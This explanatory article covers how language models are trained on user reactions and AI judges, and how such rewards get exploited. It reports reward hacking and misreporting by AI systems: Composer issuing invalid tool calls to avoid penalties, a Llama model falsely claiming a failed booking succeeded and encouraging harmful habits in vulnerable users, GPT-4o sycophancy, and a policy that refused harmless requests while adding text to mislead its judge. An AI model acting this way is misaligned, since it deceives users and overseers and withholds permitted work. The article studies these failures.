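The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion. The model behind Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how Cursor trains the model on programmers' responses to its suggestions.

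In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model learns to make no suggestion when p is lower. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and for jumps to other places in the code.

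Cursor updates the policy directly on users' reactions, without a reward model. This update is only correct for suggestions written by the policy being updated, so before each training step Cursor ships the latest version to users and collects their reactions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. At the average rate, the model handles 25 to 33 million requests in that time. If a tenth of them led to a visible suggestion (a share assumed for illustration), each step would have about 3 million labels, twice as many as Meta bought for all of Llama 2. With that many labels, a developer has less need for a reward model to get more use out of each one.

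The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The benefit was fewer interruptions. If, for illustration, users had previously accepted one suggestion in five, the number they rejected would have fallen by about a quarter.

Acceptance is a fairly good label for code completion, because programmers usually know what they were about to write and can check a short suggestion at a glance. But they may still delete an accepted suggestion a minute later. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new model in its Copilot assistant had a 12% higher acceptance rate and produced 20% more characters that users accepted and kept. The second measure is harder to raise with trivial or quickly deleted suggestions.

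### When the model can avoid being graded

Cursor later extended the method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours that turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions and ships it. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Cursor published no margins of error. It also found the rewards so noisy that training needs large batches even when the data is fresh.

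Composer learned to exploit the reward in two ways. Cursor discarded examples in which the agent made an invalid tool call (such as a badly formed request to read a file or run a command), so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and those failures never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as negative examples. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the agent was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

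In both cases, Composer avoided a likely penalty by taking an action that had none. Tab's reward is also zero when it makes no suggestion, but this is intentional, because a programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing, whereas someone who has asked an agent for an edit still needs it.

Jackson and colleagues argue that models have a harder time getting away with cheating in live training, because cheating that passes on a benchmark is less likely to satisfy real users, and each exploit effectively becomes a bug report. This holds only if someone notices the exploit and corrects it. Cursor's formula would have kept rewarding the unnecessary questions, even with new data, until staff changed it.

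Labels will also arrive more slowly as agents take on longer tasks. Composer's users currently respond within an hour of a suggested edit, but Cursor expects they will sometimes return only every few hours. Each reaction should then be more informative, because it will be about a finished piece of work. User reactions are only part of Composer's training. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, including tasks where the agent restores a deleted feature and automatic tests check the result.

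### Hearts, thumbs and follow-up messages

Chat users seldom leave explicit reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained on "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages received one, so collecting the 100,000 examples with hearts in their million-example dataset would take roughly 100 million messages. The lack of a heart on the other 900,000 examples is a weak negative label, because most users who like an answer don't react.

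These labels also don't compare two answers to the same prompt. To measure how much this matters, Han and colleagues took a public set of preference pairs and kept only one answer from each, marked as good or bad. A reward model trained on the single answers was only about 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap narrowed with more data.

The model that Han and colleagues trained on Love reactions predicted them well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in users' Love reactions. But Meta had not optimized any of those versions for Love reactions. Han and colleagues then optimized for them by adding the model's score to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested each version on at least a million prompts from users.

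| Weight on Love score | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from 1,000 hearts per million messages to about 1,280. The chatbot got the extra hearts mainly by becoming more cheerful and by saying goodbye. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The most heavily optimized version sometimes said goodbye on every turn. The Love model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

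Nie and colleagues, who worked on Meta's character chatbots, found similar problems with thumbs-up data. Users tended to skip the button after a clarifying question and press it after the final answer, so a model trained on this data favoured long answers over questions. Thumbs-up rates also differed between kinds of conversation, so the model could score well by recognizing a romantic role play instead of judging the reply. The team used such models only as an additional score for choosing among candidate answers to train on, not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

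Composer's reward encouraged clarifying questions too strongly. Han and colleagues' chatbot had the opposite problem, asking about half as many follow-up questions after training on hearts. A question is useful because it leads to a better answer, which a label on a single message doesn't capture.

Follow-up messages carry more information than an emoji. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks for only YES or NO, gets a full sentence and complains. The method measures how the complaint changes the probability the model gives to each word of its original answer, then discourages the words that became less likely. This shows which part of the answer was wrong, which a thumbs-down can't. *WildReward* (2026) instead grades users' next messages for satisfaction on a five-point scale. Many messages, such as "Okay, next question", reveal nothing about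 satisfaction. The instructions then allow the automatic grader to base the grade on the quality of the answer, so some labels reflect the grader's opinion rather than the user's.

### What users reward and what serves them

All these reactions can be fresh and still mislead. Suppose an answer's reward-model score, users' immediate reaction to it and its real benefit to them are all on the same scale. Then

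score − benefit = (score − reaction) + (reaction − benefit)

Fresh labels reduce the first difference, because they record how users react to the policy's current answers, but they leave the second unchanged. If users like flattery, they will favour it in this month's labels as much as they did in last year's. A more accurate model of their reactions may even train the policy to produce the flattery they respond to best.

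OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update, which finished rolling out on 25 April 2025, made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when that was bad for them. It validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and gave no figures, so we can't tell how much of the problem came from the thumbs data.

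The checks before launch failed for a related reason. OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good and users in a small A/B test liked the model, but none of the deployment tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, the same kind of signal it had just used to train the model. Some expert testers said the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched anyway. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, 28 April.

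Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes offer early versions to volunteers. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems in areas such as deception or personality, even when A/B test results look good. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said it would weight long-term user satisfaction heavily when using feedback.

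Long-term measures better reflect what serves people, but they take time to collect. Han and colleagues measured whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after they started, and warned that such signals are much harder to model than hearts. A product that updated its model every two hours would have gone through 168 versions in 14 days. Developers therefore have to choose between fresh labels and labels that reflect later consequences, or use both and accept that the long-term labels will be off-policy.

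Users' thumbs ratings seem to reflect harm only when users notice it before rating. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, ran an automatic classifier on more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude to find ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to do so received thumbs-up ratings more often than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average where users had acted on Claude's advice or judgements in ways they often came to regret. The study can't show how the same users would have rated a better answer. Severe cases are also rare. In a separate sample of ordinary conversations, fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort beliefs.

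*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment in which 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose which to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

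A small minority of users can teach a model harmful behaviour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels from simulated users. In one setting, a booking tool failed out of the user's sight, and the model learned to claim the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked for therapy-like advice, and only 2% of them rewarded encouragement of harmful habits such as drug use. The model learned to recognize those users and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else proper advice.

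More labels would not fix this problem, because a policy that treats 98% of users well and exploits the other 2% earns more reward than one that treats everyone well. Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way because the model normally has no information about who will judge its answer, although convincing answers can mislead experts too.

The obvious safeguards worked only partly. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, had little effect. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data with another model stopped the false booking claims, but the policy then learned to talk users out of booking. A model trained with 2% exploitable users scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, whose background descriptions made the vulnerable ones fairly easy to recognize.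 The result shows that training on user feedback can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it would happen in a real product.

### Votes on Arena

On Arena, a public site also known as Chatbot Arena and LMArena, visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models. Because these votes are blind comparisons of answers to the same prompt, they are closer to ordinary preference labels than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are. But the voters are self-selected and write their own prompts. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that voters lean towards software developers, and that removing duplicates from five months of prompts cut the total by about 20%.

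Developers can also overfit to the voters. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4. Several of them work for Cohere, which has its own models on the site. If all 27 variants had been equally good, the best score would still have been about two standard errors too high by luck alone. The researchers also found that when they raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test made from Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. This is only moderate evidence of overfitting, because MMLU might miss real improvements in conversation and GPT-4o, rather than people, judged the Arena test.

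Votes can also go out of date because the voters change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models that had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of votes in which people judged both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it rose even among votes from the same person. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes for one model or the other showed no trend.

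Comparisons therefore stay valid longer than verdicts on a single answer, but most reactions inside products are verdicts on a single answer. A thumbs-down from last year may reflect a lower standard than one from today, even if the model is the same. Developers can correct for much of this change in standards if they keep collecting judgements of some old, unchanged models. Chen and colleagues used votes on other models to estimate how much harsher voters had become each month. Correcting for this reduced the average upward trend for a given model from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

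## AI judges in place of human labellers

Users react to only a small share of answers, and some of the answers they reward are bad for them. An AI judge can assess every answer the policy produces, using any written standard the developer chooses. Developers would need hardly any fresh human labels if the judge's verdicts always matched people's, but AI judges make mistakes, and training a policy against a judge pushes it towards answers the judge overrates.

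### From written instructions to labels

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced human labels in the part of an assistant's training that teaches it to avoid harm. People supplied about ten written principles (the constitution) and a few examples. A model trained only to be helpful answered prompts that crowdworkers had designed to provoke harmful replies. The model then repeatedly criticized and rewrote its answer, each time using a randomly drawn principle, and the team fine-tuned a model on the final versions.

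That model then wrote two answers to each prompt. A language model answered a multiple-choice question about which was better according to one of the principles, and its choices became preference labels. Bai and colleagues combined these with human labels on helpfulness, trained an ordinary reward model on the combined set and optimized the policy against it.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to those trained with human labels on harm. Some of that advantage probably comes from a change in the goal, which accompanied the change in the source of the labels. Earlier crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies, while those who compared the finished assistants were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Even so, the comparison shows a benefit of the method, because a developer who rewrites a principle can have the AI relabel everything at once, whereas existing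 human labels still reflect the old instructions.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, researchers at Google used a plain grading prompt instead of a constitution. The prompt described the task, showed a text and two summaries of it, and asked the judge to explain its reasoning before answering "1" or "2". They used the probabilities of the two answers as the label, so a 60–40 verdict counted as a weaker preference than a 95–5 one. Because the order of the summaries can affect an AI judge's choice, they asked about each pair twice, with the summaries swapped, and averaged the results. Their largest judge picked the same position both times for 18% of pairs, and their smallest did so for 56%.

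### How closely AI labels match human ones

The Google team then trained one policy on AI labels and another on human labels, and had people evaluate both.

| Human evaluation | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

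When evaluators compared the two policies directly, the one trained on AI labels won 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpfulness, neither clearly different from a tie. But its reward model was less accurate at predicting human choices between summaries (74.2% against 79.3%). The policies may have tied anyway because the team chose each final policy by checking several candidates with another language model and reading a dozen examples, which would tend to exclude badly overoptimized ones. The tie is therefore good evidence about moderate optimization but weak evidence about longer runs.

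The largest judge agreed with human labels on 78% of summary pairs, while people agreed with each other on 73% to 77%. This comparison favours the judge, because the team tested it only on pairs where the human annotator had been highly confident. With the best prompts, agreement with human labels was 69% on helpfulness and 72% on harmlessness.

Equal agreement rates also don't make a person and an AI judge interchangeable. Suppose each pair has one right choice, and each person independently gets it wrong with probability q. Two people then agree with probability

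(1 − q)² + q²

which is 75% when q is about 15%. A judge that agrees with individual people 75% of the time has the same 15% error rate, provided its errors are unrelated to theirs. But people's independent errors cancel out over many labels, whereas the reward model will learn a judge's consistent habit, such as picking the longer of two close answers.

More recent judges do well on narrower questions. Mahmoud and colleagues compared how three frontier models from early 2026 and medical and science experts judged whether an answer met each criterion of a rubric. The models scored between 79 and 81 on F1, a measure out of 100 that counts both wrongly credited and wrongly rejected criteria. That is within the range other studies report for experts compared with one another. However, agreeing on single criteria is easier than on whole answers, and the three models reversed their overall preference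 when they judged without the rubrics.

### The price of an AI label

In 2023 the Google team estimated that an AI label cost 6 cents, about a tenth of its 67-cent estimate for a human one. The calculation assumed that GPT-4 would read 830 tokens and write 61 tokens of reasoning, twice for each pair:

cost = 2 × (830 × input price + 61 × output price)

AI labels cost much less than human labels at the prices Yang and colleagues gave in August 2026. A label costs 0.7 cents with Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, and 0.03 cents with GPT-4o mini, a much weaker judge. The 20,000 chat labels that would cost about $39,000 from people through a vendor would cost about $136 from Sonnet. Each additional thousand tokens of reasoning would add 1.5 cents per label at Sonnet's price.

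At these prices, a developer can afford to have the judge score every answer in a training run. Ziegler et al. scored two million answers when they trained GPT-2 to summarize. Scoring each one with a single Sonnet call, at the same token counts, would cost about $6,800, compared with $600,000 for people paid 30 cents a judgement.

### Grading every answer as the policy writes it

A reward model fitted to AI labels goes out of date in the same way as one fitted to human labels. To avoid that, the judge has to grade answers during training. The Google team tried this by having a small judge score each new answer from 1 to 10 and using the score directly as the reward. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% to 40% over those from a policy trained with a reward model fitted to the same judge's labels. Correcting for length narrowed the result to 56% to 44%. The improvement may not all come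 from fresher judgements, because a reward model also loses some accuracy when it learns to imitate a judge.

Guo and colleagues introduced a related method, online AI feedback, in 2024. The current policy writes two answers, an AI judge picks one, and the policy learns from the choice straight away. Human evaluators preferred its results to those of offline training. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI judge agrees with people more often when it scores answers than when it chooses between them. Its method, which learns from the scores, did better than online AI feedback, although GPT-4 Turbo judged that comparison.

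As with users' reactions, though, fresh judgements solve only part of the problem. Direct grading uses the judge's verdict as the reward, which removes the mismatch between old labels and new answers. But the judge's verdicts still differ from what people want, and collecting more of them does not remove that difference.

Optimization can make even a rare error common. Suppose all answers are equally good, but the judge adds an undeserved bonus b to those with some feature, which the reference policy gives to a share p of its answers. By Monteiro Paes and colleagues' formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β, the share after optimization is

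p·e^(b/β) / (1 − p + p·e^(b/β))

If one answer in a thousand has the feature at first and the bonus is 0.5, the share rises to 13% with β = 0.1 and to 96% with β = 0.05. The judge grades every one of these answers as they become common, and gives each the same wrong bonus.

### What policies learn to exploit

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran an experiment much like this calculation. They added 0.5 to an AI judge's score whenever an answer showed a chosen feature: certain words, a certain layout, a blessing, or self-praise. They then trained a four-billion-parameter model against the altered judge, on instruction-following and on health questions. In six of the eight combinations of feature and task, the model learned to exploit the bonus, while its score without the bonus fell or stopped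 improving.

The damage could leave the model worse than before training. With the bonus for self-praise, its score on a health test fell from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without any bonus raised it to 47.4. A short run could have missed the problem, because exploitation on the instruction-following task began around step 116 for the favoured words, 301 for the layout and 478 for self-praise. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model starts exploiting a bias sooner if the favoured feature already tends to appear in good answers, because ordinary training then makes that feature more common. Self-praise was more typical of bad answers early on, which would explain the delay.

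Judges with no planted bias show the same pattern. When Mahmoud and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini as a judge of the starting policy's medical answers, 10% of its judgements wrongly credited a criterion. By the end of training, three stronger models unanimously rejected 65% of the new credit it gave. The two figures aren't directly comparable because they have different denominators, but a developer who had checked the judge only before training would have greatly underestimated how often it would give undeserved credit.

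One such weakness is that the judge may accept an answer's own claim to be correct. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes answers that earned an average rubric score of 0.83 during training. The average fell to 0.42 when a revised prompt told the judge not to give credit for such claims alone and to quote the text that met each criterion. This fix needs no new labels, but someone first has to notice that the policy is exploiting the weakness.

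Stronger judges may not detect overoptimization. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge and trained smaller judges on about 164,000 of its scores. Policies trained against small judges that gave a score without reasoning first showed the usual overoptimization. A larger judge delayed it but didn't prevent it, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it either.

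Other small judges learned to reason first, by imitating the gold judge's reasoning. Policies trained against these judges kept improving according to the gold judge, which would count as success in most gold-reward experiments. But when Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 answers from one policy, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they found that every answer refused a harmless request and added text that misled the judge into rating the refusal highly. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to warn against this, without success.

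The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that wasn't used in training. With GPT-4.1 judging, the policy won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash in the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, close to the 92% of OpenAI's much stronger o3. A person who had asked for an essay and got a refusal would have seen the problem at once. Policies trained from two other models did less well on this test, so the trick doesn't always work on a new judge.

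The judges' agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers did not predict how the gold judge would score policies trained against them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement, the best judge that scored immediately reached 88, and the smaller of the two reasoning judges reached 86. Yet the gold judge's scores fell for policies trained against the judge that scored immediately and rose for those trained against the reasoning judge. The researchers could not tell from either result whether people would like the answers.

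### When the policy judges itself

A developer can also let the judge change along with the policy. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model for both roles. They started with Llama 2 70B, 3,200 examples of human-written conversation and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. The model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each three times. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt became a training pair for DPO, and the updated model repeated the process.

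The win rate of Yuan and colleagues' self-judging model against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% after one round of judging itself and to 20.4% after two. The model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows, and they expect the gains to level off.

The model also got better at reproducing human rankings. But the ranked answers came from a fixed public dataset, so this improvement doesn't show that the model could still judge its own latest answers correctly.

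*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a simplified version in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. Combining that reward with a KL penalty measured from the latest policy gives

new probability ∝ p × exp(log p / β) = p^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them, which adds no information about what people want. If one answer starts out twice as likely as another, it is four times as likely after one round and 256 times as likely after three. This helps when the model's most likely answer is usually right, which may be why such rewards have worked well on reasoning tasks, in some cases better than trained reward models. When the most likely answer is wrong, each round makes the model more likely to give it.

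### Why a second judge can miss the same mistakes

A separate judge is an obvious safeguard, but it helps only if it makes different mistakes. Earlier studies had found that AI judges favour their own writing, which researchers call self-preference. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that they also favour other models that make similar mistakes. To measure similarity, they compare how often two models give the same answer with how often unrelated models of the same accuracy would:

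similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two unrelated models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions agree 81.3% of the time, mostly because both are right. If two models with the same accuracy agree 90% of the time, their similarity is 0.46, which means they often choose the same wrong option.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers from a range of other models to difficult questions, without an answer key. A judge's marks correlated strongly with its similarity to the model it was marking (0.84 on average). Accuracy explains part of this correlation, because accurate models resemble accurate judges and deserve higher marks. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct, but the models scored 41%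 and 51% respectively on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

They also compared 130 models and found that more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the test used multiple-choice questions, so the trend may not extend to judgements of style or helpfulness. If it does, panels of judges will become less useful. When each judge's errors have variance s² and any two judges' errors have correlation c, the variance of the average of n judges' errors is

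s² × (c + (1 − c)/n)

With c = 0.6, three judges have 73% of the error variance of one, and no number of judges can bring it below 60%.

Developers often train a model on text written by a stronger one, then use the stronger one as a judge. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges clearly favoured models trained on their own text, though this was harder to detect on subjective questions. The bias was larger for smaller trained models.

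A related effect may have influenced Zhang and colleagues' results on European languages. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model using a reward model built on Qwen3. A newer Qwen judge preferred the trained version to the original in all seven languages, with an average win rate of 61%. With Magistral, a judge from the French company Mistral, the average win rate was 52%, and the original won in English and Danish. The Qwen judge may have shared the reward model's preferences. Magistral is also less accurate on a multilingual test (79% against 91%), so its verdicts may be noisier. The experiment had no human ratings that could show which explanation is right.

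Some developers now choose their judges by comparing them with other AI judges. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) tested five candidate judges on 40 answers from the starting policy and measured how well each matched the majority verdict of GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. This quickly eliminates weak judges, but it can't reveal a mistake that all three frontier models make, or one that appears only in answers the policy learns to write later.

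### Where AI judges work well

AI judges still have strong advantages. A fixed version of a judge with fixed instructions keeps the same standard for months, while voters on Arena became harsher over time. The judge's scores vary slightly between readings, but a developer can average several readings for a few cents. For standards that people can state clearly, such as avoiding harm, policies trained on AI labels have matched or beaten those trained on human labels.

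A better judge also allows more optimization. Mahmoud and colleagues scored their medical runs on HealthBench, a test with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained against GPT-4o mini scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With gpt-oss-120b as the training judge, the score was still rising at the last checkpoint. For a run of that length, paying for the stronger judge may help more than buying a small batch of human labels for the weaker one. The benefit depends on the task, though, since the weak judges that Ye and Benton tested were already fairly useful for research plans but poor for stories.

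Developers can also keep a judge up to date by training it on tasks where a program can check the answer. The Chinese company Moonshot did this for its model Kimi K2 in 2025. During reinforcement learning, it kept training the judge on the model's latest answers to checkable tasks, and used the same judge to compare answers to tasks that a program can't check. Because the program's checks don't rely on a language model, they can correct mistakes that all AI judges share, such as accepting a confident but wrong calculation. The checks don't show the judge how much detail people want or whether a story is dull, so any improvement in judging those qualities depends on how well its skills transfer.

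Training a judge to match known scores isn't enough to make it robust either. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge purely by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for scoring close to the gold judge. It agreed with the gold judge as closely as their smaller reasoning judge did, but policies trained against it still overoptimized.

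## Combining a few human labels with many AI labels

At 0.7 cents a label, an AI judge can grade a million answers for about $7,000. That many grades would give the judge's average score very precisely, but they wouldn't show how far it is from the average score that people would give. A few hundred human labels can show that difference, and the developer can then use it to correct the judge's average.

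### Correcting the judge's average

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of the policy's current answers people would accept. The judge grades 10,000 answers and accepts 70%. People and the judge then both grade another 200 randomly chosen answers. People accept 66% of these and the judge accepts 72%, so the judge's acceptance rate is 6 points too high. The corrected estimate is 70% minus 6 points, or 64%.

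Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. With N answers that only the judge has scored and n that people have scored too,

estimate = average judge score over the N answers + average of (human score − judge score) over the n answers

The estimate is right on average however poor the judge is, as long as both sets are random samples of the same policy's answers.

Skipping the correction can be very misleading. In every application that *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) reports, confidence intervals calculated from uncorrected machine predictions missed the true value. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compared machine translation systems. The 95% intervals from one AI judge were very narrow but contained the true difference between systems only about 30% of the time. After correction with 20 to 200 human-scored inputs, the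 intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from the human scores alone.

### How many labels one human label is worth

If AI labels are free, the developer can find the judge's overall average exactly, and the only uncertainty left comes from the human sample. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight λ that sets how far to rely on the judge. With Y for the human score and f for the judge's, the variance of the estimate is

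[Var(Y) + λ²·Var(f) − 2λ·Cov(Y, f)] / n

The best weight is λ = Cov(Y, f)/Var(f), which gives

Var(Y) × (1 − r²) / n

where r is the correlation between the two scores. Human labels alone would give Var(Y)/n, so each human label now counts for 1/(1 − r²) labels.

| Correlation r | Labels that one human label counts for | Human labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 81% |
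| 0.95 | 10.3 | 90% |

The weight matters most with a weak judge. If both scores have the same variance, the plain correction (λ = 1) makes each human label count for 1/(2 − 2r) labels. That is less than one when r is below 0.5, so the developer would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge. With the best weight, the judge can't make the estimate less precise.

Chen, Guo and Li (2026) suggest a rule of thumb for planning in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*: the share of human labels saved is about r². With a limited number of AI labels, the share falls to r² × N/(N + n), where N is the number of AI labels and n is the number of human labels. At r = 0.9 and with 200 human labels, adding 800 AI labels makes each human label as informative as 2.8 human labels used alone. With 10,000 AI labels the figure rises to 4.9, and millions more would raise it only to 5.3.

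To compare two versions of a policy, the developer needs the correlation between the judge's score differences and people's. A judge may score both versions low on hard prompts and high on easy ones, as people do, and still not help show which version is better. People should also judge both versions on the same prompts. In Gao, Sicilia and Shi's six datasets, using different prompts for the two systems raised the variance of the corrected estimate by 11% to 167% on average.

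Disagreement among people makes a high r hard to reach. If people mislabel 15% of pairs, as agreement of about 75% between them suggests, a judge that always chose correctly would match a single human label only 85% of the time. When each side wins about half the comparisons, r is twice the agreement rate minus one, or 0.7 in this case. Even a perfect judge would therefore only halve the number of human labels needed to measure a win rate near 50%. (The developer would still need human labels because they wouldn't otherwise know the judge was perfect.) An r of 0.9 would require 95% agreement, which is more realistic for clear factual criteria than for overall preference.

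### When the judge is no better than the policy

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can save at most half of the human labels. The theorem has several conditions:

- Every answer is either good or bad, and the judge's verdict is also one or the other.
- People label a random sample.
- The method of combining the labels is unbiased.
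- The judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are good.

Under these conditions r² can't exceed 0.5.

A high agreement rate between the judge and people doesn't guarantee a saving in human labels. Suppose 90% of a policy's answers are good and 90% of the judge's verdicts are right. In the best case for the developer, the judge catches every bad answer and its only mistakes are flagging good ones. It then flags 20% of the answers, of which half are really bad, and the developer still needs human labels to learn that fraction. Here r² is 0.44, and each human label counts as much as 1.8 would without the judge. If the judge instead misses as many bad answers as it wrongly flags good ones, each label counts as much as only 1.2. A judge that accepts everything is also right 90% of the time, but its verdicts don't improve the estimate at all.

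A more accurate judge raises the limit. Each human label can be as useful as up to four without the judge if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, and up to 20 if it makes a tenth as many.

Dorner and his co-authors checked the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and on MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' answers. When the judge gave yes-or-no verdicts, adding AI labels made each human label worth less than two, and often much less on MMLU. The exception was when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge express degrees of confidence helped a little, and raised the value slightly above two for a model 5% less accurate than the judge. The judges date from 2024, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it evaluates, so the limit still applies to better judges if the models they evaluate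 improve at the same rate.

A judge that has become less accurate than the policies it evaluates can also rank them in the wrong order. Dorner and colleagues prove that, on yes-or-no questions, a judge reverses the true order of the policies if they all get right everything it gets right, plus some questions it gets wrong. This happens because every extra right answer contradicts one of the judge's wrong answers.

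The factor-of-two limit doesn't always apply. Some answers are much easier to check than to write, so a judge can be more accurate than a policy that is better at the task. People can also label a carefully chosen sample instead of a random one, although dividing the questions into groups and sampling within each rarely gained more than a factor of two in the paper's tests of strong models. And the theorem often doesn't cover win rates, because the model's "score" is then the share of comparisons it wins. If a judge agrees with people 75% of the time and the policy wins 60% of its comparisons, the judge's accuracy is higher than the policy's score, so the theorem doesn't apply. The saving is still 1/(1 − r²), which tends to be small because people disagree with each other.

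The same mathematics applies when cheap human labels replace expensive ones. If crowdworkers are less accurate than the policy, their labels can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most half. At $86 per expert comparison of professional work, that saving could still be worthwhile.

### What carries over to training

The theorem is about measuring an average, but training depends only on the differences between scores. In the first example, the developer learned that the judge's scores were 6 points too high on average. Subtracting 6 points from every score would not change those differences, so the policy's training would stay the same. To improve the reward, the developer has to learn which answers the judge overrates.

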